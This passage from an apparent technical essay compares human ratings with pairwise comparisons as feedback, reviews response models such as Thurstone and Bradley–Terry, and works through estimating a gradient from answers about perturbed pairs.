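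The best-known result in the other direction comes from machine translation. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to improve a translation system using people's judgments of its output. An earlier attempt with about 148,000 five-star ratings from users of a shopping site had produced disappointing results, and the researchers suspected the ratings were unreliable. This time, they had 16 students rate 800 German-to-English translations on a five-point scale and 14 others compare the same translations in 400 pairs, with an option for no preference.

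Agreement among the students was similarly low for ratings (0.23) and comparisons (0.24), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kreutzer and colleagues then standardized the ratings by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. If one student gives four translations 4, 5, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2, 1 and 2, their standardized scores are identical. Standardizing raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. Comparisons have no equivalent correction, but it is less necessary because a rater's general harshness cancels out when they compare two translations.

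Kreutzer and colleagues also tried discarding some of the data. Every student had judged some items twice, so they could drop the students who contradicted themselves most. That left 8 of the 16 raters and 5 of the 14 comparers. Separately, they dropped the items that caused the most disagreement, keeping at least 70% of the items.

| Data included | Agreement, ratings | Agreement, comparisons |
|---|---|---|
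| Everything, as given | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Everything, ratings standardized | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Most self-consistent raters only, ratings standardized | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Least disputed items only, ratings standardized | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The gap between 0.51 and 0.39 is the strongest result for ratings, but it depends on the filter. It compares eight people with five others, chosen with different cutoffs, and dropping items instead of people puts comparisons slightly ahead. With all the data included, the only statistically significant difference was between the raw and standardized ratings. Even so, the results are evidence against the view that people clearly compare better than they rate. Standardizing is easy, removes one of the main errors that comparisons are supposed to avoid, and keeps information about the size of differences. But it can't correct for day-to-day shifts in a person's standards,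 because it adjusts all of that person's scores in the same way.

The comparers were somewhat more consistent with themselves. Their answers to repeated items scored 0.51 on the same scale, against 0.40 for the raters, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparers also found their task slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 on a scale where 10 was very easy, against 4.8 for the raters. Zhao and colleagues also repeated some pairs, and their experts gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time, depending on the expert.

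Two small studies from 2026 reached opposite results on agreement between raters. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how well ten captions fit their images, then made ten comparisons between captions of different images and ten between two captions of the same image. The researchers turned the ratings into preferences, leaving out ties. On average, two people agreed 85% of the time when they rated captions, 95% when they compared captions of different images and 90% when they compared captions of the same image.

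The 95% is due in large part to easy questions. According to average ratings from an earlier dataset, the captions in those pairs differed by 2.57 points on a five-point scale. The ten captions that people rated differed from each other by about 1.4 points on average, and captions of the same image differed by 1.16. The fairer comparison is therefore between 90% and 85%, a small gap for eight people and ten questions.

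In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to judge paintings for beauty and for how much they liked them, and kept the five whose answers varied enough to analyze. Two people's comparisons matched between 44% and 60% of the time on average, depending on the kind of painting and the question, while preferences derived from their ratings matched between 68% and 85% of the time. People choosing at random between two options would match about half the time. Each average uses only five comparisons per person, and leaving out tied ratings removed some of the hardest pairs from the ratings but not from the comparisons. Low agreement may also reflect different tastes rather than mistakes.

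### Speed

Most of these studies found that comparing was faster than rating, but by very different amounts. Yang and colleagues' lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to make a comparison and 4.7 minutes to give a rubric score. In Bethi and colleagues' study, a comparison took 11 seconds on average and a rating took 27. In Minni and colleagues' study, both took about 10 seconds, probably because people spent most of the time reading and had to read two captions for each comparison.

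The times in Shah and colleagues' experiments are less impressive than they look, because they cover whole tasks and participants may have given fewer answers in the comparison version, which arranged the same questions in pairs. If the ten photographs in the age task made five pairs, a comparison took about 6 seconds and an estimate of one person's age took 7.

For the comparison loop, however, time per answer understates how much time comparing saves, because a mirrored pair needs either one comparison or two ratings. At the speeds in the caption study, the comparison takes about 10 seconds and the two ratings about 20. At the lawyers' speeds, the comparison takes about 2 minutes and the ratings about 9. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent 15 times as long comparing as rating because they were ranking a whole set of paintings, which takes many comparisons. An engineer who only wants to know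 which of two versions is better does not need a full ranking.

Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have compared quickly by relying on shortcuts, such as favoring the longer answer, whereas a rubric makes them check each criterion in turn. If so, the lawyers were faster partly because they took less care, and the same shortcuts explain why length influenced their choices.

### Learning from the answers

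Kreutzer and colleagues also tested how useful the answers were for training. They trained one model on the ratings and another, a preference predictor, on the comparisons. They used both models to score 1,314 new translations and correlated the scores with how much editing each translation needed to match a human one. A good model gives lower scores to translations that need more editing, so the correlation should be strongly negative. It was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons.

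Training on ratings also produced the better translation system. Kreutzer and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Their system started at 27.0 and reached 28.1 when trained on predicted ratings and 27.8 when trained on the preference predictor.

They interpret these results as showing the importance of reliable feedback, but the preference predictor more likely did worse because it had less to learn from. The same 800 translations provided 800 scores but only 400 preferences, and a preference contains less information than a score. In another experiment, they replaced the students with an automatic quality score, which makes no human errors. The correlations were then −0.26 with ratings and −0.13 with comparisons, so removing the human errors did not help the preference predictor.

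With more data, that disadvantage can almost disappear. Minni and colleagues trained one model on 9,988 caption ratings and another on the same number of comparisons. The rank correlations between their predictions and people's average ratings were 0.811 and 0.800. The researchers derived these comparisons from averaged ratings, so the experiment didn't test whether people compare reliably. But it suggests that a learner can recover most of an ordering from comparisons if it has thousands of them.

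### Pairs as close as the loop produces

None of these six studies used pairs as similar as two slightly perturbed versions of one picture. Kreutzer and colleagues selected pairs with large differences in an automatic quality score. The experts in Zhao and colleagues' study compared half of all possible pairs in each set. Many of those pairs must have been similar in quality, but each consisted of two different paintings.

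Both formats look good when items are far apart, since even someone with a very rough scale can tell a 1 from a 5. Those results may not hold for items that are close together. Errors should cancel better between similar items, but the difference the rater has to notice also shrinks, and at some point every answer is a guess in either format.

There is limited evidence about how well comparisons work on closer pairs. When Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' comparisons, they ordered excellent and intermediate answers correctly on 97% of tasks and neighboring levels correctly on 88%. With rubrics, the figure was 57% for both. In the caption study, four of the pairs with the same image differed by less than one point on the five-point scale, and 30 of the 32 answers about them matched the dataset's order. For the other six pairs, 46 of 48 answers matched. Comparisons thus stayed mostly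 accurate as the gap narrowed, but even the closest caption pair differed by 0.4 points, and two captions of one image can describe quite different things.

Some of the students who compared translations said the hardest ones to tell apart were those that were similar or bad in similar ways. Kreutzer and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower when both translations contained errors and resembled each other. The two versions in a mirrored pair are alike too, but they need not contain errors.

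To test whether ratings or comparisons work better for a particular system, an engineer could adapt the pilot study that Shah and colleagues recommend. For the picture, the engineer would make pairs with a known order, for instance by blurring one version slightly more, and keep the differences as small as those in the loop. Some viewers would score the versions on separate occasions, some would score them side by side, and some would only choose the better one. None of the six studies had raters score two items side by side, so they can't separate the benefit of seeing both versions from the benefit of not having to use numbers.

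## How the chance of an answer depends on the size of the difference

To predict how accurate a rater will be on pairs as close as those in the comparison loop, an engineer needs a response model. This model gives the probability of each answer as a function of D = v(a) − v(b), the difference in latent value between the two items, or the amount by which a is better than b.

### Exact, bounded-error and smooth raters

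Chen and colleagues define three response models. An exact rater always picks the better item, so C(a, b) is +1 if D is positive and −1 if D is negative. If D is zero, each answer has probability 1/2.

A bounded-error rater picks the better item with probability at least p, where p is a fixed number above 1/2. If p is 0.6, this rater is right at least 60% of the time, whether the difference D is ten points or a millionth of a point. An engineer can get a nearly exact result from such a rater by repeating a question and taking the majority answer. With 101 independent answers, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But a person who remembers their last answer, or makes the same mistake every time, does not give independent answers.

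A smooth rater's answers depend on the size of D:

P(C(a, b) = +1) = R(D)

R is a smooth curve with R(0) = 1/2. Swapping the items swaps the probabilities, so R(−D) = 1 − R(D). The slope at zero, γ, must be positive. It is the rater's sensitivity, or how quickly the probability of an answer moves away from 1/2 as D moves away from zero. Chen and colleagues also require a bounded third derivative, which rules out sharp bends.

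The smooth rater is the most realistic of the three for the comparison loop. A viewer can only guess between two pictures that differ by less than the eye can detect, but the exact and bounded-error models assume that the viewer still does better than chance.

In all three models, the "better" item is the one with the higher value to the rater. *Three Psychophysical Laws* makes a similar point about qualities that nobody can measure physically: the proportions in Thurstone's method are of similar judgments, not correct ones.

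### Thurstone's two impressions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) observed that people who compare the same pair on different occasions don't always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression an item makes on a person fluctuates. A person's impression of picture a is v(a) plus a random error with standard deviation σ₁, and their impression of picture b is v(b) plus a random error with standard deviation σ₂. Both errors are normally distributed.

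The viewer picks a if it makes the better impression, which happens whenever b's error exceeds a's by less than D. The difference between two such errors is also normal. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation, τ, is √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), where r is the correlation between the errors. This gives Thurstone's model:

P(C(a, b) = +1) = N(D/τ)

N(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When the difference is zero, the chance of an answer changes with the difference at a rate of about 0.4/τ, so steadier impressions, which have a smaller τ, make answers more sensitive to small differences.

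The correlation r accounts for shared errors, which cancel when two items are compared. In Thurstone's example, a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both handwriting samples, which makes r positive and τ smaller. In the earlier example of a viewer whose mood and lighting changed from day to day, r is about 0.92 for pictures seen together, and τ falls from 1.48 to 0.42. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample makes the other look worse. He thought this was slight for complicated items such as handwriting, and suggested setting r to zero. If the two errors also have the same standard deviation σ, τ is √2 × σ. Thurstone called this simplest version Case V.

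Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the other standard model in 1952. It uses a slightly different curve:

P(C(a, b) = +1) = 1/(1 + e^(−4γD))

The odds of picking a over b are then e^(4γD), so each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by the same factor. Language model developers often use this model to describe how people choose between two responses.

Suppose a viewer's impressions of a picture have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, as the ratings did in the first slider example. Then τ is about 7.1 and γ is about 0.056. The table gives the probability that this viewer picks the better picture. The gap of 0.6 points is one notch of brightness, and the gaps of 2.8 and 9.6 are those in the first two mirrored pairs of the comparison loop. The table also includes an exact rater and a bounded-error rater who is right exactly 75% of the time.

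| Difference in value | Exact | Bounded-error | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 75% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| 2.8 | 100% | 75% | 65.4% | 65.3% |
| 9.6 | 100% | 75% | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% | 99.8% | 98.9% |

When set to the same sensitivity, the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models give almost the same probabilities for small differences but differ more for large ones. At a difference of 20 points, the viewer makes a mistake about once in 430 answers under Thurstone's model and about once in 90 under Bradley and Terry's. The comparison loop uses small differences, so the choice of model matters little there.

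### What mistakes reveal

An exact rater gives less information about the size of a difference than a rater who makes mistakes. The exact rater in the table answers the same way at 0.6 points as at 20, so their answers show only which picture is better. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* gives the example of three functions of the distance from a best point. As the distance grows, one falls steadily, one falls more and more slowly, and one has a sudden drop. An exact rater gives identical answers for all three, because the closer point is always better.

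A smooth rater prefers the better picture 53% of the time when the gap is 0.6 points and 91% of the time when it is 9.6. If the answers split almost evenly, an engineer can infer that the pictures are close in value. In the earlier example about crimes, if the impressions of all three offenses vary equally, the proportions of 90% and 55% correspond to gaps of 1.28τ and 0.13τ under Thurstone's model. On that assumption, the second offense is about ten times as far from the first as the third is. If the judges had been exact and had all shared the same values, both proportions would have been 100%.

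This inference depends on the items being equally hard to judge. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives a counterexample with three handwriting samples, A, B and C. Judges' impressions of B vary one and a half times as much as their impressions of A, and their impressions of C vary one and a half times as much as those of B. 71% of judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B, but the gap between B and C is 50% larger than the gap between A and B.

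*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes a related objection to the Bradley–Terry model, arguing that how often people choose an option can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters. A viewer might notice a faint scratch on the screen 99 times in 100 and hardly care. The paper also reports that the model poorly predicted how strong people said their preferences were. This is a serious problem when comparing very different items. It matters less within a mirrored pair, whose two versions should be about equally hard to judge, but some kinds of change may still be easier to see than others.

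### The comparison gradient

A smooth rater's answers also contain information about the gradient. The rater prefers a nearby point y to the current settings x with probability R(v(y) − v(x)), which is 1/2 when y equals x. The comparison gradient, G(x), lists how quickly this probability rises as y moves away from x along each parameter.

To relate it to the gradient of v, move a distance h from x in some direction u. The probability that the rater prefers the new point is

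p(h) = R(v(x + hu) − v(x))

By the chain rule, the rate of change of p is the slope of R at the current difference in value, multiplied by the slope of v along u. At h = 0 the difference in value is zero, so the slope of R is γ. The same holds for every direction, which gives

G(x) = γ∇v(x)

where ∇v(x) is the gradient of v at x.

For the picture, the gradient of v was (0.6, −0.8) and γ is 0.056, so the comparison gradient is about (0.034, −0.045). Raising the brightness by one notch increases the chance that the viewer prefers the new picture from 50% to about 53.4%, as in the table. Raising the contrast by one notch lowers the chance to about 45.5%. The comparison gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of v, and its length is the fastest rate at which a small change can raise the chance of being preferred. If that length is close to zero, no small change will be preferred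 to the current version much more than half the time.

An exact rater has no comparison gradient wherever v has a slope, because the slightest improvement raises the probability of "better" from 1/2 to 1, and a jump has no derivative. An engineer can still find the direction of v's gradient from a single exact rater, because the answers switch from "worse" to "better" as u turns from a downhill to an uphill direction.

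The formula also requires the viewer to be equally sensitive to changes in every direction. Suppose the viewer finds contrast harder to judge than brightness, so that τ is twice as large for changes in contrast. From one-notch changes to each slider separately, the engineer would estimate a ratio of 3 notches of brightness for every 2 of contrast, when the true ratio is 3 for every 4. The estimate would have the right signs but the wrong direction. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* avoids this problem by assuming that a rater's answers depend only on the difference in value.

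### A factor that comparisons cannot reveal

To recover the gradient of v, the engineer would have to divide the comparison gradient by γ, but comparisons alone can't determine γ. A second viewer might value every difference in the picture at twice as many points, but have errors of 10 points rather than 5 in their impressions. For this viewer, one notch of brightness is worth 1.2 points and τ is 14.1. D/τ is the same as before, so the second viewer also prefers the brighter picture 53.4% of the time. Doubling v and halving the sensitivity leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, whichever pictures the engineer shows.

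Any method of estimation therefore produces the same distribution of estimates for both viewers, however much data it uses, even though the first viewer's gradient has length 1 and the second's has length 2. The best compromise is to guess 1.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in each case. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that, for one of the two viewers, the average squared error must be at least a quarter of the squared length of the first viewer's gradient.

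Researchers have dealt with the missing factor in different ways. Thurstone used the spread of a person's impressions as the unit of the scale, so a value of 2 means twice that spread, not two units of satisfaction. Shah and colleagues assume that the noise level is known. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong to assume that the response curve is known, and they estimate the comparison gradient itself. For one viewer, this loses little, because the unknown factor doesn't affect the gradient's direction and the engineer has to choose how far to move the sliders anyway.

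### Two viewers who disagree

The missing factor becomes a much bigger problem when raters want different things. Chen and colleagues show this with an example of two raters and a single parameter. In a version restated in terms of value, the parameter is the brightness of a screen shared by two viewers, Ada and Ben. The engineer wants to raise their average value and sends each question to one of them at random.

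In one possible world, each extra notch of brightness is worth 3 points to Ada and −1 to Ben. The average slope is +1, so the engineer should make the picture brighter. In the other world, each notch is worth 1 point to Ada and −3 to Ben. The average slope is −1, so the engineer should make the picture darker.

If both viewers are exact, Ada always picks the brighter picture and Ben always picks the darker one, in both worlds. The engineer can't learn which world they are in, even by asking a million questions and recording who gave each answer. Any method that outputs "brighter" or "darker" will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. A guarantee that both viewers are right at least 90% of the time doesn't help either, since exact viewers meet it.

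Smooth raters can reveal the difference. The table shows the chance that each viewer prefers a picture one notch brighter than the current one, using Thurstone's model with the same 5-point errors for both viewers.

| | Ada | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes 3 and −1 | 66.4% | 44.4% | 55.4% |
| Slopes 1 and −3 | 55.6% | 33.6% | 44.6% |

In the first world, Ada's strong preference makes her answers more consistent than Ben's, so together they choose the brighter picture more than half the time. In the second world, Ben has the stronger preference, so they choose the darker picture more often. With many answers, the engineer can tell the two worlds apart without knowing who gave which answer.

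This works because the step is small. The response curve is nearly straight around zero but flattens further out, so a large gain to one person can't raise the share of votes much. Suppose a change gains one viewer in ten 40 points and loses the other nine 3 points each. The average gain is 1.3 points, but with the same errors as before, the change wins only about 40% of comparisons. If a change a tenth of the size has a tenth of the effect on everyone, it wins about 50.6%, so the majority now favors the change, in agreement with the average gain.

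In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average value can be lost when there are many options and each person answers one question. They use the Bradley–Terry model and assume everyone is equally sensitive to differences in value. If people pick the better option 99.3% of the time when the difference is as large as possible, no rule for choosing an option from their answers can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average value.

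Asking each person the same question several times can recover the lost information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two options. Ordinary data rarely contain such repeats. The paper cites a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare responses from language models, in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes. The proof also assumes that repeated answers are independent and that everyone has the same, known sensitivity.

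### Are people equally sensitive?

If Ada and Ben have different sensitivities, the comparison gradient is the average of their slopes after each slope is multiplied by that viewer's sensitivity. In the first world this is (3 × Ada's sensitivity − Ben's sensitivity)/2. If Ben is more than three times as sensitive as Ada, the gradient is negative and points toward a darker picture, even though a brighter one would raise the average value.

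The two worlds become indistinguishable again if, in the first, Ada's impressions have errors of 15 points and Ben's have errors of 1.7. Ada's slope of 3 then produces the same answers as a slope of 1 with 5-point errors, and Ben's slope of −1 produces the same answers as a slope of −3 with 5-point errors. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the response curve has the same slope at zero for every rater, though its shape may otherwise vary.

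Thurstone thought it was probably safe to pool different people's judgments of weights, but "not so certain" for handwriting or English compositions. He accepted pooling for practical purposes, provided the group was not split, as Ada and Ben are, by prejudices for or against particular features of a sample.

People differ in how consistently they answer. Zhao and colleagues' painting experts repeated their own answers 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the expert. If repeated answers are independent and each expert sees the same gap in value in every pair, Thurstone's model implies that the ratio of gap to noise was about 1.6 times as large for the most consistent expert as for the least consistent. The most consistent expert may have had steadier impressions or may have seen larger differences between the paintings, and we can't tell which from the answers.

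Other researchers estimate a separate sensitivity for each rater. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) and *AGORA* (2026) both do this for model raters. One version of the Judge-Aware framework also lets a rater's sensitivity change with the length of the question. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits an offset and a slope for each clinician who judged answers to questions about mental healthcare. With these adjustments, the answer preferred by the question's author always ranked in the top three of five, whereas under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model it sometimes ranked last. The paper notes that this is not an ideal test, but the result gives some reason to think experts differ in sensitivity.

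These methods can't settle the dispute between Ada and Ben because they rely on raters sharing the same values. If everyone agrees how much better one answer is than another, a rater whose choices are closer to 50–50 must be less sensitive to the difference. If people disagree, that rater could also just care less about the difference.

The assumption that raters are equally sensitive is therefore hard to defend, but it is a reasonable approximation when they have similar tastes, skill and viewing conditions. With a single rater, the engineer doesn't need it. In a mixed group, the comparison gradient still predicts which small changes will win more than half the votes, but it gives more weight to people with steady impressions, so a professional photographer with a mild preference could outweigh a casual viewer with a strong one.

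The engineer could instead estimate a comparison gradient for each viewer and scale all the gradients to the same length. Viewers with steadier impressions would then no longer have more influence, but the information about how much each viewer cares would also be lost. Ada's vote for a brighter picture and Ben's vote for a darker one would cancel exactly in both worlds.

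## From answers about perturbed pairs to a gradient estimate

A single answer gives very little information about the comparison gradient. To estimate the gradient, an engineer multiplies each answer by the direction of the perturbation that the rater judged, averages the results over many answers, and multiplies the average by the right scaling factor. The comparison loop did a rough version of the first two steps when it averaged four votes.

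### The procedure

Suppose the system has d parameters and the engineer can ask s questions before each move.

1. Choose a perturbation size h. If the parameters have limits, like the ends of a slider, keep the current settings x at least h away from them so that every version can be made.
2. Draw a random direction u of length 1, with every direction equally likely. One way is to draw d independent normal numbers and divide them all by the length of the list.
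3. Make the two versions. For a one-sided question these are x + hu and x itself. For a mirrored pair they are x + hu and x − hu.
4. Show both to the rater, in random order, and record +1 if the rater prefers x + hu and −1 otherwise.
5. Multiply u by the answer, so that a −1 reverses the direction.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are s answers, then add up the results and multiply the total by the factor below.
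7. Move x a modest distance in the direction of the estimate and start again.

The two estimates are

one-sided: d/(2hs) × the sum of C(x + hu, x)u

mirrored: d/(4hs) × the sum of C(x + hu, x − hu)u

Chen and colleagues analyze the one-sided version. Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, use mirrored pairs and move after every answer, so their s is 1. They also assume the rater's sensitivity γ is known and divide by it, so they estimate the gradient of v.

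### Why the average recovers the gradient

With two parameters, write the comparison gradient as (G₁, G₂) and the direction as (u₁, u₂). For a small h, the rater prefers x + hu to x with a probability of about

1/2 + h(G₁u₁ + G₂u₂)

The mean answer is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which is 2h(G₁u₁ + G₂u₂). Step 5 multiplies this by u, and the first entry of the result is

2h(G₁u₁² + G₂u₁u₂)

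Over all directions, u₁u₂ averages to zero, because for every direction there is an equally likely one with the sign of u₂ flipped. The average of u₁² is 1/2, since u₁² + u₂² is always 1 and both squares have the same average. This leaves 2h × G₁/2. With d parameters, the squares sum to 1 and each averages 1/d, so the result is 2hG₁/d, and multiplying by the factor d/(2h) gives G₁. The other entries work the same way. The versions in a mirrored pair are twice as far apart, which doubles the mean answer, so the factor is half as large.

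When a pair differs along the gradient, the rater tends to favor one side, so those answers survive the averaging. When it differs at right angles to the gradient, the answers are close to random and cancel out.

This derivation treats the probability as a straight line near x. Chen and colleagues also prove, without this approximation, that for directions of length 1 the average one-sided estimate equals the slope of the preference probability averaged over all points within a distance h of x. Liu and colleagues describe the same effect for measured values, where the average estimate is the gradient of a smoothed copy of the function. The systematic error, or bias, is therefore the difference between the average slope in a small region and the slope at its center.

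### A worked example

Suppose a picture has two sliders, and a viewer likes it best with the first at 3 and the second at 1.5. Its value to the viewer is

v(x) = −(x₁ − 3)² − (x₂ − 1.5)²

Both sliders are now at 1. The slopes there are −2(1 − 3) = 4 and −2(1 − 1.5) = 1, so the gradient is (4, 1). The viewer answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with γ = 1/4, which gives

P = 1/(1 + e^(−D))

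and a comparison gradient of (1, 0.25). The engineer knows none of this and has only the answers.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the engineer first varies one slider at a time, using mirrored pairs and the same number of questions for each slider. The formula for each slider then reduces to the mean answer divided by 4h.

With h = 0.1, the first pair has the first slider at 1.1 and 0.9. These two settings differ in value by 0.8, and the viewer prefers the higher setting 69% of the time, for a mean answer of 0.380. The second pair differs in value by only 0.2, and the viewer prefers the higher setting 55% of the time, for a mean answer of 0.100. Dividing both mean answers by 0.4 gives an estimate of (0.950, 0.249), close to (1, 0.25).

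With h = 0.5, the values differ by 4 and 1. The viewer now prefers the higher setting 98% of the time for the first slider and 73% for the second. The mean answers are 0.964 and 0.462, and dividing them by 2 gives the estimate (0.482, 0.231). Following the true gradient would move the first slider four times as far as the second, but following the estimate would move it only about twice as far.

The error comes from the response curve, which flattens at large differences. The curve had already flattened for the first slider but had barely begun to for the second.

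### How mirrored pairs cancel curvature

The curvature of v added nothing to that error, because the mirrored pairs cancel its effect. Raising the first slider by 0.5 gains 1.75 points, while lowering it by 0.5 loses 2.25. With a constant slope of 4, the gain and the loss would both be 2. The curvature lowers each version's score by 0.25, so it drops out of the difference between them, which is exactly 4.

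In general, for a small h,

v(x + hu) ≈ v(x) + h × (slope along u) + h² × (curvature term)

v(x − hu) ≈ v(x) − h × (slope along u) + h² × (curvature term)

Reversing u doesn't change the curvature term, so subtracting the second line from the first cancels it and leaves 2h times the slope. For a quadratic function, such as v in the example, this is exact at any distance. For other functions, any error comes from curvature that differs between the two sides.

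One-sided questions can badly mislead an engineer who only tries increases. Raising the second slider from 1 to 2 moves it from below the best setting to the same distance above it, so the two versions have the same value. The viewer would choose between them at random, and the engineer would conclude that the slider doesn't matter. A mirrored pair with that slider at 2 and 0 differs by 2 points in value, and the viewer prefers the higher setting 88% of the time.

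Random directions protect one-sided questions from this mistake, because u and −u are equally likely and the curvature cancels over many questions. Mirrored pairs cancel it within each question, so they also work when the engineer chooses the directions by hand. However, a mirrored pair requires making two new versions, while a one-sided question requires only one if people are already using the current version.

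### How large to make the perturbation

A large h makes each question easier to answer but distorts the estimate. A small h reduces the distortion but makes the answers nearly random, so the engineer needs far more of them.

In the example, each answer is +1 or −1 with some mean m, so its standard deviation is √(1 − m²). The average of n answers has a standard deviation of √((1 − m²)/n). For 10% precision, this has to be a tenth of m, which requires

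n = 100(1 − m²)/m²

For the first slider at h = 0.1, the mean answer m is 0.380 and the number of answers n is about 590. Halving the perturbation h to 0.05 lowers m to 0.197 and roughly quadruples n, to about 2,470.

| h | Mean answers | Average estimate | Error in direction | Answers for 10% precision on first slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.197, 0.050 | (0.987, 0.250) | 0.2° | 2,470 |
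| 0.1 | 0.380, 0.100 | (0.950, 0.249) | 0.7° | 590 |
| 0.2 | 0.664, 0.197 | (0.830, 0.247) | 2.5° | 130 |
| 0.5 | 0.964, 0.462 | (0.482, 0.231) | 11.6° | 8 |

The last column shows only random scatter, or variance. Eight answers at h = 0.5 give a precise estimate of the wrong value, 0.482.

The second slider's slope is harder to measure, and getting it to within 10% at h = 0.1 would take about 10,000 answers. But the engineer mainly needs the direction, and the second slider contributes little to it. With 590 answers for each slider, the error in the second slope is typically about 0.10, or 40% of its value, but the direction is typically off by only about 6°.

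The best h depends on how many answers the engineer can collect. With 100 answers per slider, the total error from bias and scatter is smallest at an h of about 0.18. With 1,000, it is smallest at about 0.12. More answers reduce the scatter but not the bias, so the engineer should use a smaller perturbation when more answers are available. The best h changes slowly, though, falling by only a third when the number of answers rises tenfold.

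An engineer who doesn't know v can't calculate these numbers, but can use the answers to check whether h is too large. If the response is close to a straight line, halving h roughly halves the mean answer. The first slider's mean answer falls from 0.380 to 0.197, or nearly half, when h goes from 0.1 to 0.05. It falls only from 0.964 to 0.762 when h goes from 0.5 to 0.25, so 0.5 was too large.

The engineer can also undo the distortion if they know the response curve. Under this Bradley–Terry model, the log odds equal the difference in value. At h = 0.5, odds of about 55 to 1 and 2.7 to 1 correspond to differences of 4 and 1, which gives the gradient (4, 1) exactly. However, this relies on the part of the curve where the viewer rarely makes a mistake, where the standard models disagree most. A few careless clicks would greatly change odds of 55 to 1. The method also needs enough answers about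 each pair to estimate a probability, so it doesn't work with a new random direction for every question.

### General bounds on the error

Chen and colleagues prove bounds for the one-sided estimate with random directions. If the gradient of v can't change faster than some fixed rate, the length of the bias is at most

k₁h + k₃‖∇v‖³h² + k₄h⁵

where ‖∇v‖ is the length of the gradient of v. If the curvature of v also can't change faster than some fixed rate, the bound improves to

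(k₂ + k₃‖∇v‖³)h² + k₄h⁵

The constants depend on how sharply v and the response curve bend, but not on the number of parameters. The second bound has no term in h because the effects of curvature in opposite directions cancel. To keep the estimate within a small error ε of the comparison gradient, h therefore only has to shrink in proportion to √ε instead of ε, so the perturbations can be much larger.

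In the worked example, the bias of the mirrored estimate for a slider with slope a is about a³h²/12. The first slider is four times as steep as the second, so its bias is about 60 times as large (0.050 against 0.0008 at h = 0.1). A large perturbation therefore shrinks the estimates of the steepest slopes, which matter most, more than it shrinks the others.

The variance of the one-sided estimate, meaning its average squared distance from its own mean, is at most

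d²/(4h²s)

The same argument for mirrored pairs gives a variance bound of d²/(16h²s), a quarter of the bound for one-sided questions. Part of this advantage comes from the two versions being 2h apart instead of h. A one-sided question with a perturbation of 2h has the same variance bound, but one of its versions is twice as far from x, where v may behave differently.

The bound is large because every answer produces an estimate of the same length. With two sliders and h = 0.1, each mirrored answer gives 5u or −5u, although the comparison gradient has a length of only about 1.03. For example, an answer of +1 for the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the estimate (3, 4). The procedure works only because these estimates point in many different directions, so most of their length cancels.

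Lu and colleagues bound the bias that the response curve causes in mirrored pairs, assuming that v is concave, meaning that it never curves upward. They measure this bias against the average gradient near x and find that it is at most a fixed multiple of h, however many parameters there are. A more direct calculation gives a bound that grows in proportion to d. They avoid this growth by averaging over directions before approximating the response curve.

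All of these guarantees need a limit on how steep v can be. Chen and colleagues prove that without one, no method using a fixed number of comparisons can guarantee any bound on its average squared error. T answers have only 2^T possible combinations, which is too few to distinguish all possible slopes. In the example, if the first slope were 40 instead of 4, the viewer would pick the better version 99.97% of the time at h = 0.1. If it were 400, they would almost never make a mistake. The engineer couldn't tell these two slopes apart from a few hundred answers, and would have to make h smaller.

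### Exact raters and the choice of directions

An exact rater causes the same distortion at every h. In the worked example, raising either slider slightly is an improvement, so an exact viewer answers +1 to every mirrored pair. Both mean answers are 1, so the estimate points in the direction (1, 1). The true direction is 14° from the first slider's axis and the estimate is 45° from it, and more answers will not reduce this 31° error. A bounded-error rater who is right exactly 75% of the time gives mean answers of 0.5 and 0.5, so the estimate points in the same direction.

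This also explains the error at h = 0.5 with the smooth viewer, who made few mistakes about the first slider at that value of h. The estimate was 26° from the first slider's axis, between the correct 14° and the exact viewer's 45°.

Using more directions fixes the problem. An exact viewer prefers x + hu whenever u is within 90° of the gradient. After the engineer reverses the directions that lose, all the votes lie in a half-circle centered on the gradient. If they are spread evenly over it, their sideways parts cancel and their average points along the gradient.

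With mirrored pairs only along the two axes, the average estimate points at 45°. Adding the two diagonals brings it to 22.5°, and using eight evenly spaced lines brings it to 11.25°, less than 3° from the true direction. Random directions get as close as the engineer likes, given enough answers, but they can't be used to recover the gradient's length. Halving h doubles the length of the exact viewer's average estimate, whatever v is.

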